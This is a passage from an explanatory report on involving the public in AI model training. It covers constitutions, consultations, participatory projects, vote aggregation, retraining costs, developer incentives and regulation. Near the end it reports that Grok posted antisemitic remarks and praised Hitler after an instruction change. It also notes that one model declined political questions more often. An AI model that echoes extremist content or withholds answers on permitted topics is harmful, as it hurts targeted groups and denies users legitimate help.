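But the opinion groups are based on voting patterns, not race or religion. Suppose 12% of each group belongs to the same ethnic minority, and everyone in that minority rejects a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement would score 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77 and enter the constitution. The sample also may not have represented ethnic minorities accurately, because the survey company's tools did not allow selection by race.

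Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the pretraining data, the human feedback on helpfulness and the random seed. The model trained on the public constitution had lower BBQ bias scores in all nine social categories and did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Only about half of the two constitutions' ideas overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and disability bias fell comparatively far.

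This is good evidence that changing the rules can change a model's answers without new pretraining text, but weaker evidence that the model became fairer in general. The public model also declined political questions more often, so it may just have become more likely to withhold judgment. That is an improvement when a question invites a stereotype, as in BBQ, but it wouldn't help a model that has to rank applicants.

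The experiment also doesn't show that the public had to be involved, because Anthropic's staff could have written the same principles and got the same model. But staff hadn't written them, which is one reason to ask the public. Another is that people may have a right to a say, whatever the effect on bias.

Participants also had little control over how the model used their principles. Huang and colleagues let the model resolve conflicts between principles and didn't directly measure whether it followed each one. *C3AI* notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles.

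The public constitution did not become a lasting way to govern Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a much more detailed document, *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the company's own vision for the model. According to the document, people inside and outside Anthropic and several Claude models contributed to it, and it is the final authority on that vision.

### Larger and more international consultations

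Anthropic has since consulted far more people. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, it used an AI interviewer to talk to Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages over one week in December 2025. In *Societal Impacts*, the company says it uses such research to change Claude's behaviour and develop new tests.

An interview lets people raise problems that a list of statements would miss. But the participants were all users, so the study left out people who can't afford Claude, avoid it, or know it only through decisions others make with it. Participants could describe their hopes and concerns, but none had a vote on what the company did next.

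The Model Spec is OpenAI's main description of how its models should behave. After pilot studies with around 1,000 people, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries for *Collective alignment* (2025). Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

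A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness and honesty. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. But the 80% depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. If so, the model would tend to agree with people even where the Spec's wording didn't support their rankings.

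Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Proposals that affected more fundamental rules were less likely to be adopted. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants. It measured agreement with its rules but did not measure whether the changes made its models less biased.

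That division of power continued in 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final version, with public feedback as one source of ideas. In October, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, by the company's account, OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the model within them. People whom a model judges or describes have no role in that arrangement unless they are also users or developers.

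Reserving the final decision is sometimes reasonable. One of OpenAI's reasons for internal review is that a participant who judges one political message can't see the risk of someone producing a million of them. The company could still commit to publishing a reason for every rejection or to letting an outside body review its rejections. Either commitment would give participants more influence without making every survey result binding.

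### Projects that share the building work

BigScience, the project behind the BLOOM model, let participants decide much more. Over 1,000 researchers from more than 60 countries worked together for about a year, from 2021 to 2022, with computing time on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 human languages. Any three or more participants fluent in another language could have it added if they committed to choosing its sources and guiding the processing.

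About 62% of the corpus came from sources that participants had selected and documented. The rest was web text, and fluent speakers helped set its filters. Participants also helped develop a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. These decisions were about the general model itself, so collaboration is possible above Suresh and colleagues' ceiling. But the participants were mostly researchers with the skills and time to volunteer. The people affected by their decisions had much less say, and someone still had to coordinate the project.

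BLOOM's overall scores on English and French sentence pairs were close to the neutral 50%. This result can't be credited to participation, because BigScience didn't train a matching model on a conventional corpus. Apertus, a later public model, also covers many languages, but that doesn't show how much speakers of those languages decided.

Aya, a project led by the research arm of the company Cohere, focused on post-training. About 3,000 people in 119 countries worked on it between early 2023 and early 2024. Volunteers wrote or corrected about 204,000 example requests and answers in 65 languages they spoke fluently. These make up only 0.04% of the full Aya collection of 513 million examples, most of which came from templates and machine translation, but a developer can give them extra weight in training.

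The first Aya model came from fine-tuning Google's pretrained mT5 on these examples. The volunteers could therefore show the model what a good answer looks like in Yoruba or Telugu, but they could not change the text from which it had already learned its associations. Tests of the finished model do not separate the volunteers' effect on bias from the effects of mT5, the templates and the translations.

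Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, comes closest to stakeholder ownership. In 2018 it asked people to read Māori phrases aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech. It used these recordings to build a speech recogniser that was about 86% accurate. The organisation kept control of the data, refused to sell it to outside companies, and wrote a licence that lets others use it only in ways that benefit Māori.

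Here the community decided the purpose, the sources and the conditions of use. But a speech recogniser for one language is a much smaller project than a general-purpose assistant, and the contributors shared a purpose that speakers of 46 languages could not be expected to share. The recogniser only transcribes speech, so its accuracy is not evidence of how it would portray Māori women or older people.

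| Project | Participants | Time or effort | What they could change | Evidence on bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | About 38 votes each | Principles for post-training | Lower in all nine BBQ categories |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | 5 to 20 prompts each | Proposals for the Model Spec | Measured agreement instead |
| BLOOM | Over 1,000 researchers | About a year | Sources, filters, languages, licence | Near-neutral scores, no matching model |
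| Aya | About 3,000 people in 119 countries | About a year | Example requests and answers | Volunteers' effect not separated |
| Te Hiku Media | About 2,500 speakers | Ten days of recording | Recordings, with the community controlling their use | Measured accuracy instead |

Only one project has a controlled result on bias, and it gave its participants little power. The projects that shared more power have no comparable test, so there is no evidence yet on whether giving stakeholders ownership, rather than only consulting them, makes a model less biased. A team could in principle get that evidence with BigScience's approach by training two smaller models that differ only in who chose the sources and filters.

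### When people disagree

Any process with many participants needs a way to combine conflicting views, and the usual methods can give different results. Suppose someone asks an assistant how families celebrate in December. Answer A describes only Christmas, B describes Christmas and other festivals, and C declines to generalise. Of the people consulted, 60% rank A first, B second and C third, while 40% rank B first, C second and A third.

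A has a majority of first places and would beat B in a direct vote. A Borda count also takes lower places into account, giving each answer two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. The average scores are:

- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

B wins because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last.

Standard preference training can behave in the same way. The reward model gives each answer a score r and predicts the share of people who prefer A to B as

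1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the rewards to fit the raters' choices. If raters compare every pair equally often, then in the best fit, the predicted shares of people who prefer an answer to each alternative add up to the same total as the real shares. This total, called the Borda score, is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A and 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for B. The answer with the higher total must get the higher reward, so B gets a higher reward than A.

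In this example, the best-fitting reward model scores B about 0.3 higher than A. It therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. The next stage of training can greatly enlarge the difference. If β is 0.1 and both answers were equally likely at the start, the formula for feedback training given earlier implies that the assistant would give B about 21 times as often as A.

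B wins only because C is on the list, though many people would consider B the fairest result here. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. Whoever chooses the candidate answers can therefore change the outcome without changing anyone's opinion. OpenAI chose the four answers that its participants ranked, and in ordinary feedback training the model itself usually generates the candidates. If a biased model seldom produces some kind of answer, raters have little chance to choose it.

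The result also stops matching a Borda count when raters compare some pairs more often than others. If C rarely appears, most comparisons are between A and B, and A can win again. Real reward models also learn from many prompts together, so they may not fit any single set of answers exactly. If the prompt hints at who is asking, such as through a language or a place, the model may learn to score A higher for some people and B higher for others.

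Group-aware consensus also selects B. Suppose everyone approves of their top two answers, and the 60% and the 40% form the two opinion groups. B scores 1 × 1 = 1, while A and C each score 0 because one group rejects each of them completely. B would still win if C were removed. But some questions have no answer that both groups accept, and this method leaves those questions out of the constitution. Suresh and colleagues point out that Anthropic dropped controversial statements, such as those on whether an AI should put the individual or the collective good first. Guidance may matter most on such questions.

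### Keeping more than one view

Pluralistic alignment tries to preserve disagreement instead of reducing it to one winner. Mihalcea and colleagues suggest it for models that serve many cultures. It can take several forms:

- **One answer with several views.** The assistant explains that many families celebrate Christmas and others keep different festivals.
- **A choice of perspectives.** A user or community can ask for answers from its own point of view, within limits that apply to everyone.
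- **Answers in proportion.** Over many conversations, the assistant gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, matching the people consulted.

OpenAI mentions a related possibility, a set of defaults that reflect different values. Such designs suit questions of taste, custom and politics, where people can accept different answers. They also make it less important whether a vote counts first choices or uses a Borda count.

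Answering in proportion to people's views, or letting users choose a perspective, works less well when some of those views are prejudiced. If 30% of people think women make bad engineers, an assistant that answers in proportion would repeat the claim in 30% of conversations, and one that offers a choice of perspectives could let an employer select that view. Someone still has to decide which views the model should represent and which it should refuse to act on.

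Some decisions allow only one answer. A model that helps to fill a job, for example, can't both recommend and reject the same applicant. The people affected would need to agree in advance on what such a model may consider and how an applicant can challenge the result. They could agree more easily on rules for one kind of job than for every use of a general-purpose model.

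## What retraining would cost

A developer must train a new model to act fully on stakeholders' choices of sources, filters or languages. It has to pay for computing, data and people, and wait for the result. The cost of computing is the easiest to estimate.

### Estimating the computing bill

For each token of training text, a model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. That gives a rule of thumb:

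operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run takes about 4.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $8.75 million.

A well-run project can reach that speed. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that their 32-billion-parameter model processed 1,960 tokens a second on each Nvidia H100 chip. That is 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by the formula, or about 40% of the chip's theoretical maximum. Many projects are less efficient. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% of the maximum for two Chinese developers. At 15%, the example would need 11.8 million chip-hours.

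The price of $2 an hour is now too low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 for actual rentals in mid-October 2026 and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. These prices raise the bill to $12.0 million and $15.4 million, respectively. Newer chips are faster but cost more. The B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so it would have to do about 3.5 times as much work per hour to match the cost of using an H100 at $2.74.

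The Swiss model Apertus, which has a 70-billion-parameter version trained on 15 trillion tokens, allows a direct check. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training this version took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the formula's result. The main run used about 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures and downtime. They think a team with everything set up could repeat it in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, which is 8.8 million chip-hours, or $24 million at $2.74 per chip-hour. The $12 million estimate therefore assumes an efficient run, and a developer could easily pay twice as much.

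### Published costs and frontier estimates

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, collects the training figures that developers of open models have published. The table uses some of these, but the Olmo and Apertus figures come directly from their developers. The last column applies the October price to every model, although some were trained on other chips.

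| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 5.7 trillion | 1.4 million | $3.8 million |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.8 million | $7.6 million |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 million | $16 million |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.4 million | $18 million |
| SEA-LION v3 70B | 70 billion | 0.2 trillion added | 0.08 million | $0.2 million |

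DeepSeek V3 cost less than the 70-billion-parameter models because it uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. SEA-LION was cheap because its developers started with a finished Llama model and trained it on another 200 billion tokens to make it better at Southeast Asian languages.

Leading commercial developers seldom publish their training costs. Poleg, whose data dashboard uses estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the most expensive training run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates cover hardware and energy and are very uncertain.

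EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. A $12 million training run would equal about six hours of that spending. A university or a small country would find the same bill much harder to pay.

### What a final run leaves out

The cost of a final run leaves out much of the work. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues report, the formula gives 780,000 chip-hours for the first stage of Olmo 3's pretraining. That stage took about 980,000, including restarts after crashes. The whole project occupied 1,024 chips for 56 days, or 1.38 million chip-hours. About nine of those days went to post-training, where the team ran each stage several times to find good settings. The total excludes the smaller models the team had used to develop the data recipe.

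Larger runs are often interrupted. Lu and colleagues cite Meta's report of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model. Problems with the chips or their memory caused more than half of them.

Research before the final run can cost far more than the run itself. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget of about $5 billion in 2024. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, over slightly later periods. At these proportions, a developer whose final run cost $12 million would spend $53 million to $125 million on research in total. A project that changes only the data should need much less, because it can reuse a known design. Denain and Wu make a similar point about companies that copy the leaders, though the figures for their three companies don't clearly confirm it.

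Small trials of a new data recipe are affordable. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers trained a model with about a billion parameters on 210 billion tokens in 15 days, using eight H100 chips. That is 2,880 chip-hours, or about $7,900. The comparison proposed earlier, which trains six models on each of two versions of a corpus, would cost about $95,000 at this size, so it makes sense to run it before spending $12 million on a recipe that might not work.

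Staff are another large expense. Pay and shares for research staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other large models from 2020 to 2023, while energy made up 2% to 6%. Lu and colleagues warn that the departure of one lead engineer can delay a frontier project by months or years.

Testing also needs people. SEA-LION's developers found no good tests for Lao or Khmer, so they had to create their own. Lu and colleagues note that this work requires a lot of human expertise, and that using a language model as the judge is circular until someone has shown that models understand the language well.

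### Restarting from a checkpoint

If most of the bias appears in the first 6.82% of pretraining, as Yahia and colleagues report, restarting from a checkpoint before that point instead of from scratch would save at most 7% of the computing, or about $0.8 million of the $12 million. The saving would probably be smaller, since much of the rise in bias came even earlier.

The cost of retraining depends heavily on whether changes late in training can undo bias learned early. The Pythia developers reduced measured gender bias by swapping pronouns in the data for only the last 7% of training. Doing the same for the example model would cost about $0.8 million. A developer who hasn't tested late changes has little reason to pay 14 times as much for a full run.

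### Paying for text

Developers have collected most of their training text from the web without paying for it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 models from scratch. It assumes that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even at that wage, each model's text would cost at least ten times as much as its training, and DeepSeek V3's would cost about 6,000 times as much.

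In the 70-billion-parameter example, 15 trillion tokens are roughly 11 trillion words, at three-quarters of a word per token. The same rates give

11.25 trillion words ÷ 1,800 words an hour × $3.85 ≈ $24 billion

or 2,000 times the computing bill. Kandpal and Raffel chose low rates on purpose. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but one edition actually cost $32 million to produce.

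This is a poor estimate of what retraining would cost, because the text already exists. It is better evidence of how much work developers have used without paying. Whether they owe anything for it is disputed. Kandpal and Raffel discuss the objection that a programmer who learns from a blog post doesn't owe the blogger part of a later pay rise, and the concern that only the richest companies could afford to pay every writer. They suggest royalties as an alternative to paying in advance.

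Royalties would be easier for a company to afford but might pay each writer little. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion. Suppose it had shared 1% of that, about $163 million, among the writers of a 15-trillion-token corpus in proportion to how much text each contributed. A 70,000-word novel would have earned its writer about one dollar. A scheme that rewarded scarce or especially useful text could pay some writers more, but Kandpal and Raffel point out that methods for measuring each text's value are still impractical for large models.

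Using text that is free to reuse avoids this cost, and one large model, Apertus, was built without restrictively licensed material. But books that are out of copyright are mostly old, and a model that relies on them could reproduce the prejudices of their time.

A developer trying to reduce bias would mainly need to pay for text that doesn't exist yet, such as writing in languages with little text online. Commissioning 100 million words, about as much as a BabyLM is trained on, would cost $214,000 at Kandpal and Raffel's rates and $80 million at the *Britannica*'s cost per word. Good writing in Hausa would presumably cost something in between.

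Rewriting existing text by machine is cheaper. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads and two for each token it writes. An 8-billion-parameter model would therefore need 4.8 × 10²³ operations to rewrite all 15 trillion tokens, about 8% of the training run. Denain and Wu note that chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training. At a tenth of an H100's maximum speed, the job would cost about $3.7 million, or less if the model rewrote only passages that mention people. The developer would still have to pay people to check samples for mistakes and new stereotypes.

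### Paying for participation

The cost of involving stakeholders depends mostly on how many hours they spend. The table shows what some of the projects described earlier would cost at $20 an hour, and adds a two-day assembly. The hourly rate and the time per task are assumptions, and many of the real participants were volunteers.

| Project | Assumed time | Participants' pay |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 1,002 people | 30 minutes each | $10,000 |
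| Assembly of 1,000 people | Two eight-hour days each | $320,000 |
| Aya, 204,000 written or corrected examples | 10 minutes per example | $680,000 |
| BigScience, 1,000 researchers | One day a month for a year | $1.9 million |

Recruiting participants for the assembly would add $50,000 to the cost of pay, assuming $50 a person. Facilitators would add $80,000, assuming one for every ten participants at $50 an hour. Translating a 30,000-word briefing into 20 languages would add $90,000 at 15 cents a word. The total, including pay, would be $540,000. Travel, childcare and live interpreting would raise it further.

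Even at three times that price, the assembly would cost much less than the $12 million training run. Sharing the work of building the model is more expensive. Twenty dollars an hour is low for researchers, and at $60 an hour the time of BigScience's participants would have cost about $5.8 million. The participants and their employers covered much of that, but a developer who wants poorer groups to take part for a year would have to pay them.

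### Time

A special retraining would also delay other work. It would take about 14 weeks if pretraining took 90 days, as it did for Apertus, and post-training took nine, as it did for Olmo 3. A company with more chips could finish sooner, but it couldn't use those chips for anything else in the meantime.

Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

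A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had merely finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to post-training anyway. If so, the pause delayed Anthropic less than it seems. Either way, a company in this race would be reluctant to spend 14 weeks on a special retraining, but Anthropic has shown that it will wait six weeks for something it considers important enough.

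Consultation need not delay retraining if it starts early. An assembly could meet while the developer is still training the previous model. A year-long project like BigScience would be harder to fit between models, unless it ran continuously and each new model used what it had produced so far.

### Changing the next model instead

The main reply to concerns about these costs is that developers regularly pretrain new models anyway. In 2022, the directors of DisinfoLab, a student-led think tank, argued in Diplomatic Courier that because retraining GPT-3 to reduce bias would be costly, OpenAI should deal with bias before training GPT-4. The argument is stronger now because, according to Lu and colleagues, the main commercial developers often replace their models within months to about a year.

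If the next training run is already budgeted, only the changes to it cost extra. The table compares the two approaches for the 70-billion-parameter example, using the estimates above.

| Extra cost, in millions of dollars | Special retraining | Changing the next planned model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 12.0 | 0 |
| Post-training | 2.3 | 0 |
| Twelve small trials | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rewriting the corpus by machine | 3.7 | 3.7 |
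| 100 million new words at the lowest rate | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two-day assembly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 18.8 | 4.5 |

Changing the next model costs about a quarter as much as a special retraining, and the savings grow with the size of the model. If a frontier run cost $300 million, a special retraining would be extremely expensive, but the assembly would still cost about half a million dollars. The totals leave out staff and new bias tests, which both approaches need. A developer who paid writers well could spend more on new text than on everything else combined.

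Retraining could also make the model worse. If a new data recipe had a 5% chance of spoiling a $300 million run, the expected loss would be $15 million, more than three times the extra costs in the table. Small trials would reduce that risk, as would adding the new text late in pretraining, when the developer could go back to a checkpoint if something went wrong.

Developers also don't always pretrain a new model from scratch. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss project updated its 70-billion-parameter model by training it on 2 trillion more tokens, including images and audio. By the formula, that takes about 13% as much computing as the original run. If other developers also build several releases on one pretrained model, they can change the data from the start less often than they release models.

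Organisations that rely on someone else's model don't choose the data for its next training run. A hospital network or a language community could train an existing open model further, as SEA-LION did, and the computing would cost about $0.2 million at that scale. But it would have to accept the original developer's choice of data and the biases that further training doesn't remove.

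## Developers' reasons for and against sharing control

Changing the next planned model would add about $4.5 million to the cost of the 70-billion-parameter example. Large developers could easily afford that, so expense alone doesn't explain why they keep most training decisions to themselves. A bigger reason is that the developer would pay for the change, while most of the harm from not making it falls on other people.

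### Who pays for a biased model

Mihalcea and colleagues illustrate the harm with invented cases. A woman who sells African bath sponges searches for "sponge" and finds that only one picture in a hundred looks like her product. A Canadian school buys a teaching tool that makes errors when students write in the local French dialect. The seller loses customers and the students lose lessons, but none of them has a contract with the company that trained the model.

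Suppose a biased model costs a million job applicants an average of $20 each (an invented figure), or $20 million in all. Spending $4.5 million to prevent this would be worthwhile for society, but a developer that bears none of that loss has no financial reason to do it. If the developer expected to pay for a quarter of the harm, or $5 million, preventing it would save the developer money. This assumes that the new data would remove the bias, which no experiment has yet shown for a full-size assistant.

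Developers lose money from some biases. If a model writes poor Swahili, Swahili speakers may choose another. But a model that marks down job applicants who write in a dialect is sold to employers, who may never notice. Developers therefore have a stronger commercial reason to fix under-representation than to fix prejudice.

### What laboratory staff say

For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine practitioners from commercial AI laboratories and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They sent 47 personal invitations, and many of those who accepted were already interested in ethical or participatory AI. All worked in North America or Europe.

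Even these interviewees mostly described methods they had heard of rather than used. They most often mentioned asking outsiders, usually experts, to comment on a product. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Groves and colleagues conclude that companies probably made little use of public participation and gave participants no power to make decisions, though some interviewees may have kept quiet about confidential projects.

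Anthropic and OpenAI have since consulted thousands of people, so participation is more common than it was then. But company staff still made the final decisions in those projects.

### Competition and speed

Developers compete on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, and a low bias score gives them little to advertise. Claude Opus already has a nearly perfect score on BBQ, and customers can't see a stereotype that shows up only across thousands of stories. One of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted to do more participatory work but considered it less urgent than making language models truthful. Others had to present fairness work as a way to increase revenue before coworkers would support it.

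A developer might also fear that reducing bias would make its model less capable. The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on this, so the developer has good reason to run small trials first, but not to exclude stakeholders.

Speed is a more serious obstacle. Leading companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, and working with a community takes time. One interviewee said a company has to invest in the relationship before it needs anything from people, but teams tended to seek participation when they ran into a particular design problem. For a language model, that could easily be after the developer has chosen the pretraining data.

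Companies also hadn't decided who was responsible for participation. Many staff had no training in working with community groups, and one interviewee said that companies didn't reward those who tried.

### Liability, secrecy and criticism

Suresh and colleagues identify weak liability as one barrier to sharing control, and the law is changing only slowly. A US court has let older job applicants bring a collective age-discrimination case against Workday, which sells hiring software. The case won't necessarily settle whether a company is liable if it only trained the general model underneath a hiring tool. New EU product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination alone.

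Secrecy about data makes it harder for stakeholders to object. Speakers of a dialect can't challenge a filter they don't know about, and writers often can't tell whether a model learned from their work. Developers don't want competitors to learn how they select and mix their data, and naming sources can invite lawsuits. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated books.

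Developers can be secretive about participation too. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought that publishing the details of a consultation could give away intellectual property. If a developer withholds those details, other companies can't learn from them. Another interviewee said that AI companies all watch one another, so a successful project might spread quickly if its developer published the results.

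Consulting critics can also embarrass a company if it rejects their advice. Yet one interviewee said that five years of bad headlines about the industry hadn't affected share prices or revenue. If that is right, fear of criticism may deter companies from consulting critics more than it pushes them to reduce bias.

Correcting a bias can bring criticism too. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after the model had drawn Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense.

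### The case for keeping control

Developers argue that a product with many millions of users needs consistent rules. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI divides these into hard rules, which users and developers can't override, and defaults, which they can. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to cause physical harm. The defaults let people predict what the model will do when nobody has given it instructions. If each community could rewrite the hard rules, someone who was refused help with a weapon under one community's rules could try another's.

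This is a good argument for having one set of hard rules, but it doesn't determine who should write them. It is also a weaker argument for having one set of defaults, since defaults are meant to vary. OpenAI itself says that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone.

Another argument against sharing control is that majorities can be prejudiced. In a 1958 Gallup poll, only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. An assistant that followed public opinion at the time would have advised against such marriages. But a company's staff would probably have shared many of the prejudices of their time, so the same objection applies to them. The risk of prejudice is a reason to protect minorities from a vote, for example by giving them a veto over how a model describes them, but not to let the company decide alone.

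Developers can also argue that someone must be accountable for the result. Survey participants don't bear the consequences of their choices, and they may not see how one choice affects another. In OpenAI's 2025 survey, for example, people judged whether a model should write erotica without having to weigh the safety of children. But a company that keeps control because it is accountable should also accept liability for harm, and technology firms have generally resisted such liability.

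Someone can still be responsible for a model when control over it is shared. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed suggested learning from the US process for approving medical devices, which involves patients. A manufacturer can be required to listen to patients and still be responsible for its device.

### The boundaries OpenAI keeps

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec so that models could use better judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining under human oversight. The company still writes the Spec and sets its boundaries. According to Newsroom America, objectivity remains a strong default. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because the user seems to want it. That should limit how much a user's prejudices shape the answers.

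One of the five values, care, includes paying attention to the circumstances of people the model's work affects. The model is therefore meant to consider a job applicant, but the applicant still has no say in what that requires. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. Stakeholders are most likely to disagree with a developer about these difficult cases, for example about whether stories about engineers should match the real proportion of women in the job.

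Relying more on judgment also weakens one of OpenAI's own arguments. In March, the company said that the public can examine and debate explicit rules, and that goals as broad as "be helpful and safe" would leave too much to the model. The more a model's conduct depends on judgment it learned in training, the less people can influence it by commenting on the written rules.

### What the law requires

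Governments have begun to regulate bias in AI, but they mean different things by it.

| Rules | Whom they bind | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Companies that provide AI for uses such as hiring | Check training data for biases that could cause discrimination, and reduce them |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of those models | Document the data and any methods used to detect bias, and publish a summary of the training content |
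| US order of July 2025 | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers | Buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Companies offering it to the public in China | Prevent discrimination and uphold "core socialist values" |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Stricter duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

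The strictest data duties therefore fall mainly on companies such as the maker of a hiring tool, which may have had no part in choosing the pretraining data for the tool's underlying model. Görge and colleagues add that standards and codes of practice give little concrete guidance on finding and reducing bias in ordinary text. The Act also encourages developers to involve affected people in design through voluntary codes of conduct, but doesn't require it.

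The US order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies only to models that federal agencies buy. In guidance from December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to obtain documents such as model cards from suppliers. A supplier can satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing its model's instructions, specifications or test results, so it may not have to change any training data.

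The EU and the US would both object to a model that rejects an applicant because of her sex, but they differ over deliberate correction. The US order describes manipulating how a model represents race or sex as a form of bias, and cites image generators that changed the race or sex of historical figures. If a developer adds text about female engineers and its model then overrepresents them compared with real life, a European regulator might see an attempt to reduce discrimination, while an American official might see the manipulation the order is meant to stop. A developer selling one model in both markets has to choose between these views or look for a version that satisfies both.

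### Grok and the power to define an error

On 21 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would use its next Grok model to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He also asked users of X, his social network, for politically incorrect but true statements. In the announcement, he didn't mention anyone outside xAI who would decide what counted as an error.

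Musk and advocates of balanced data both assume that a model trained on uncorrected web text will reproduce that text's faults, but they disagree about what those faults are. Training on machine-written text, as Musk planned, also risks passing one model's biases to the next.

xAI's first visible change was to Grok's instructions. In early July, it told the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. The company deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised. It blamed an update to the software around the model, which it said had made Grok echo users' extremist posts for 16 hours.

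Grok 4 came out on 9 July, 18 days after the announcement, which was too soon for xAI to have rewritten a full corpus and pretrained a model on it. Musk then wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics through its instructions, but that the underlying model had absorbed too much bad material. He promised more selective training data for the next model. In October, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, with many articles closely based on Wikipedia's. None of this shows that xAI carried out its plan to retrain on a rewritten corpus.

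The July posts show how quickly one owner can change a widely used model without outside review, but they are not evidence about what retraining would do. That same week, Musk objected to a Grok answer that identified misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, and he promised to fix it. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates, a subject Musk often warns about. A public consultation could also get the facts wrong, but more than one person would have to be persuaded before the model changed.

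### What has changed training decisions

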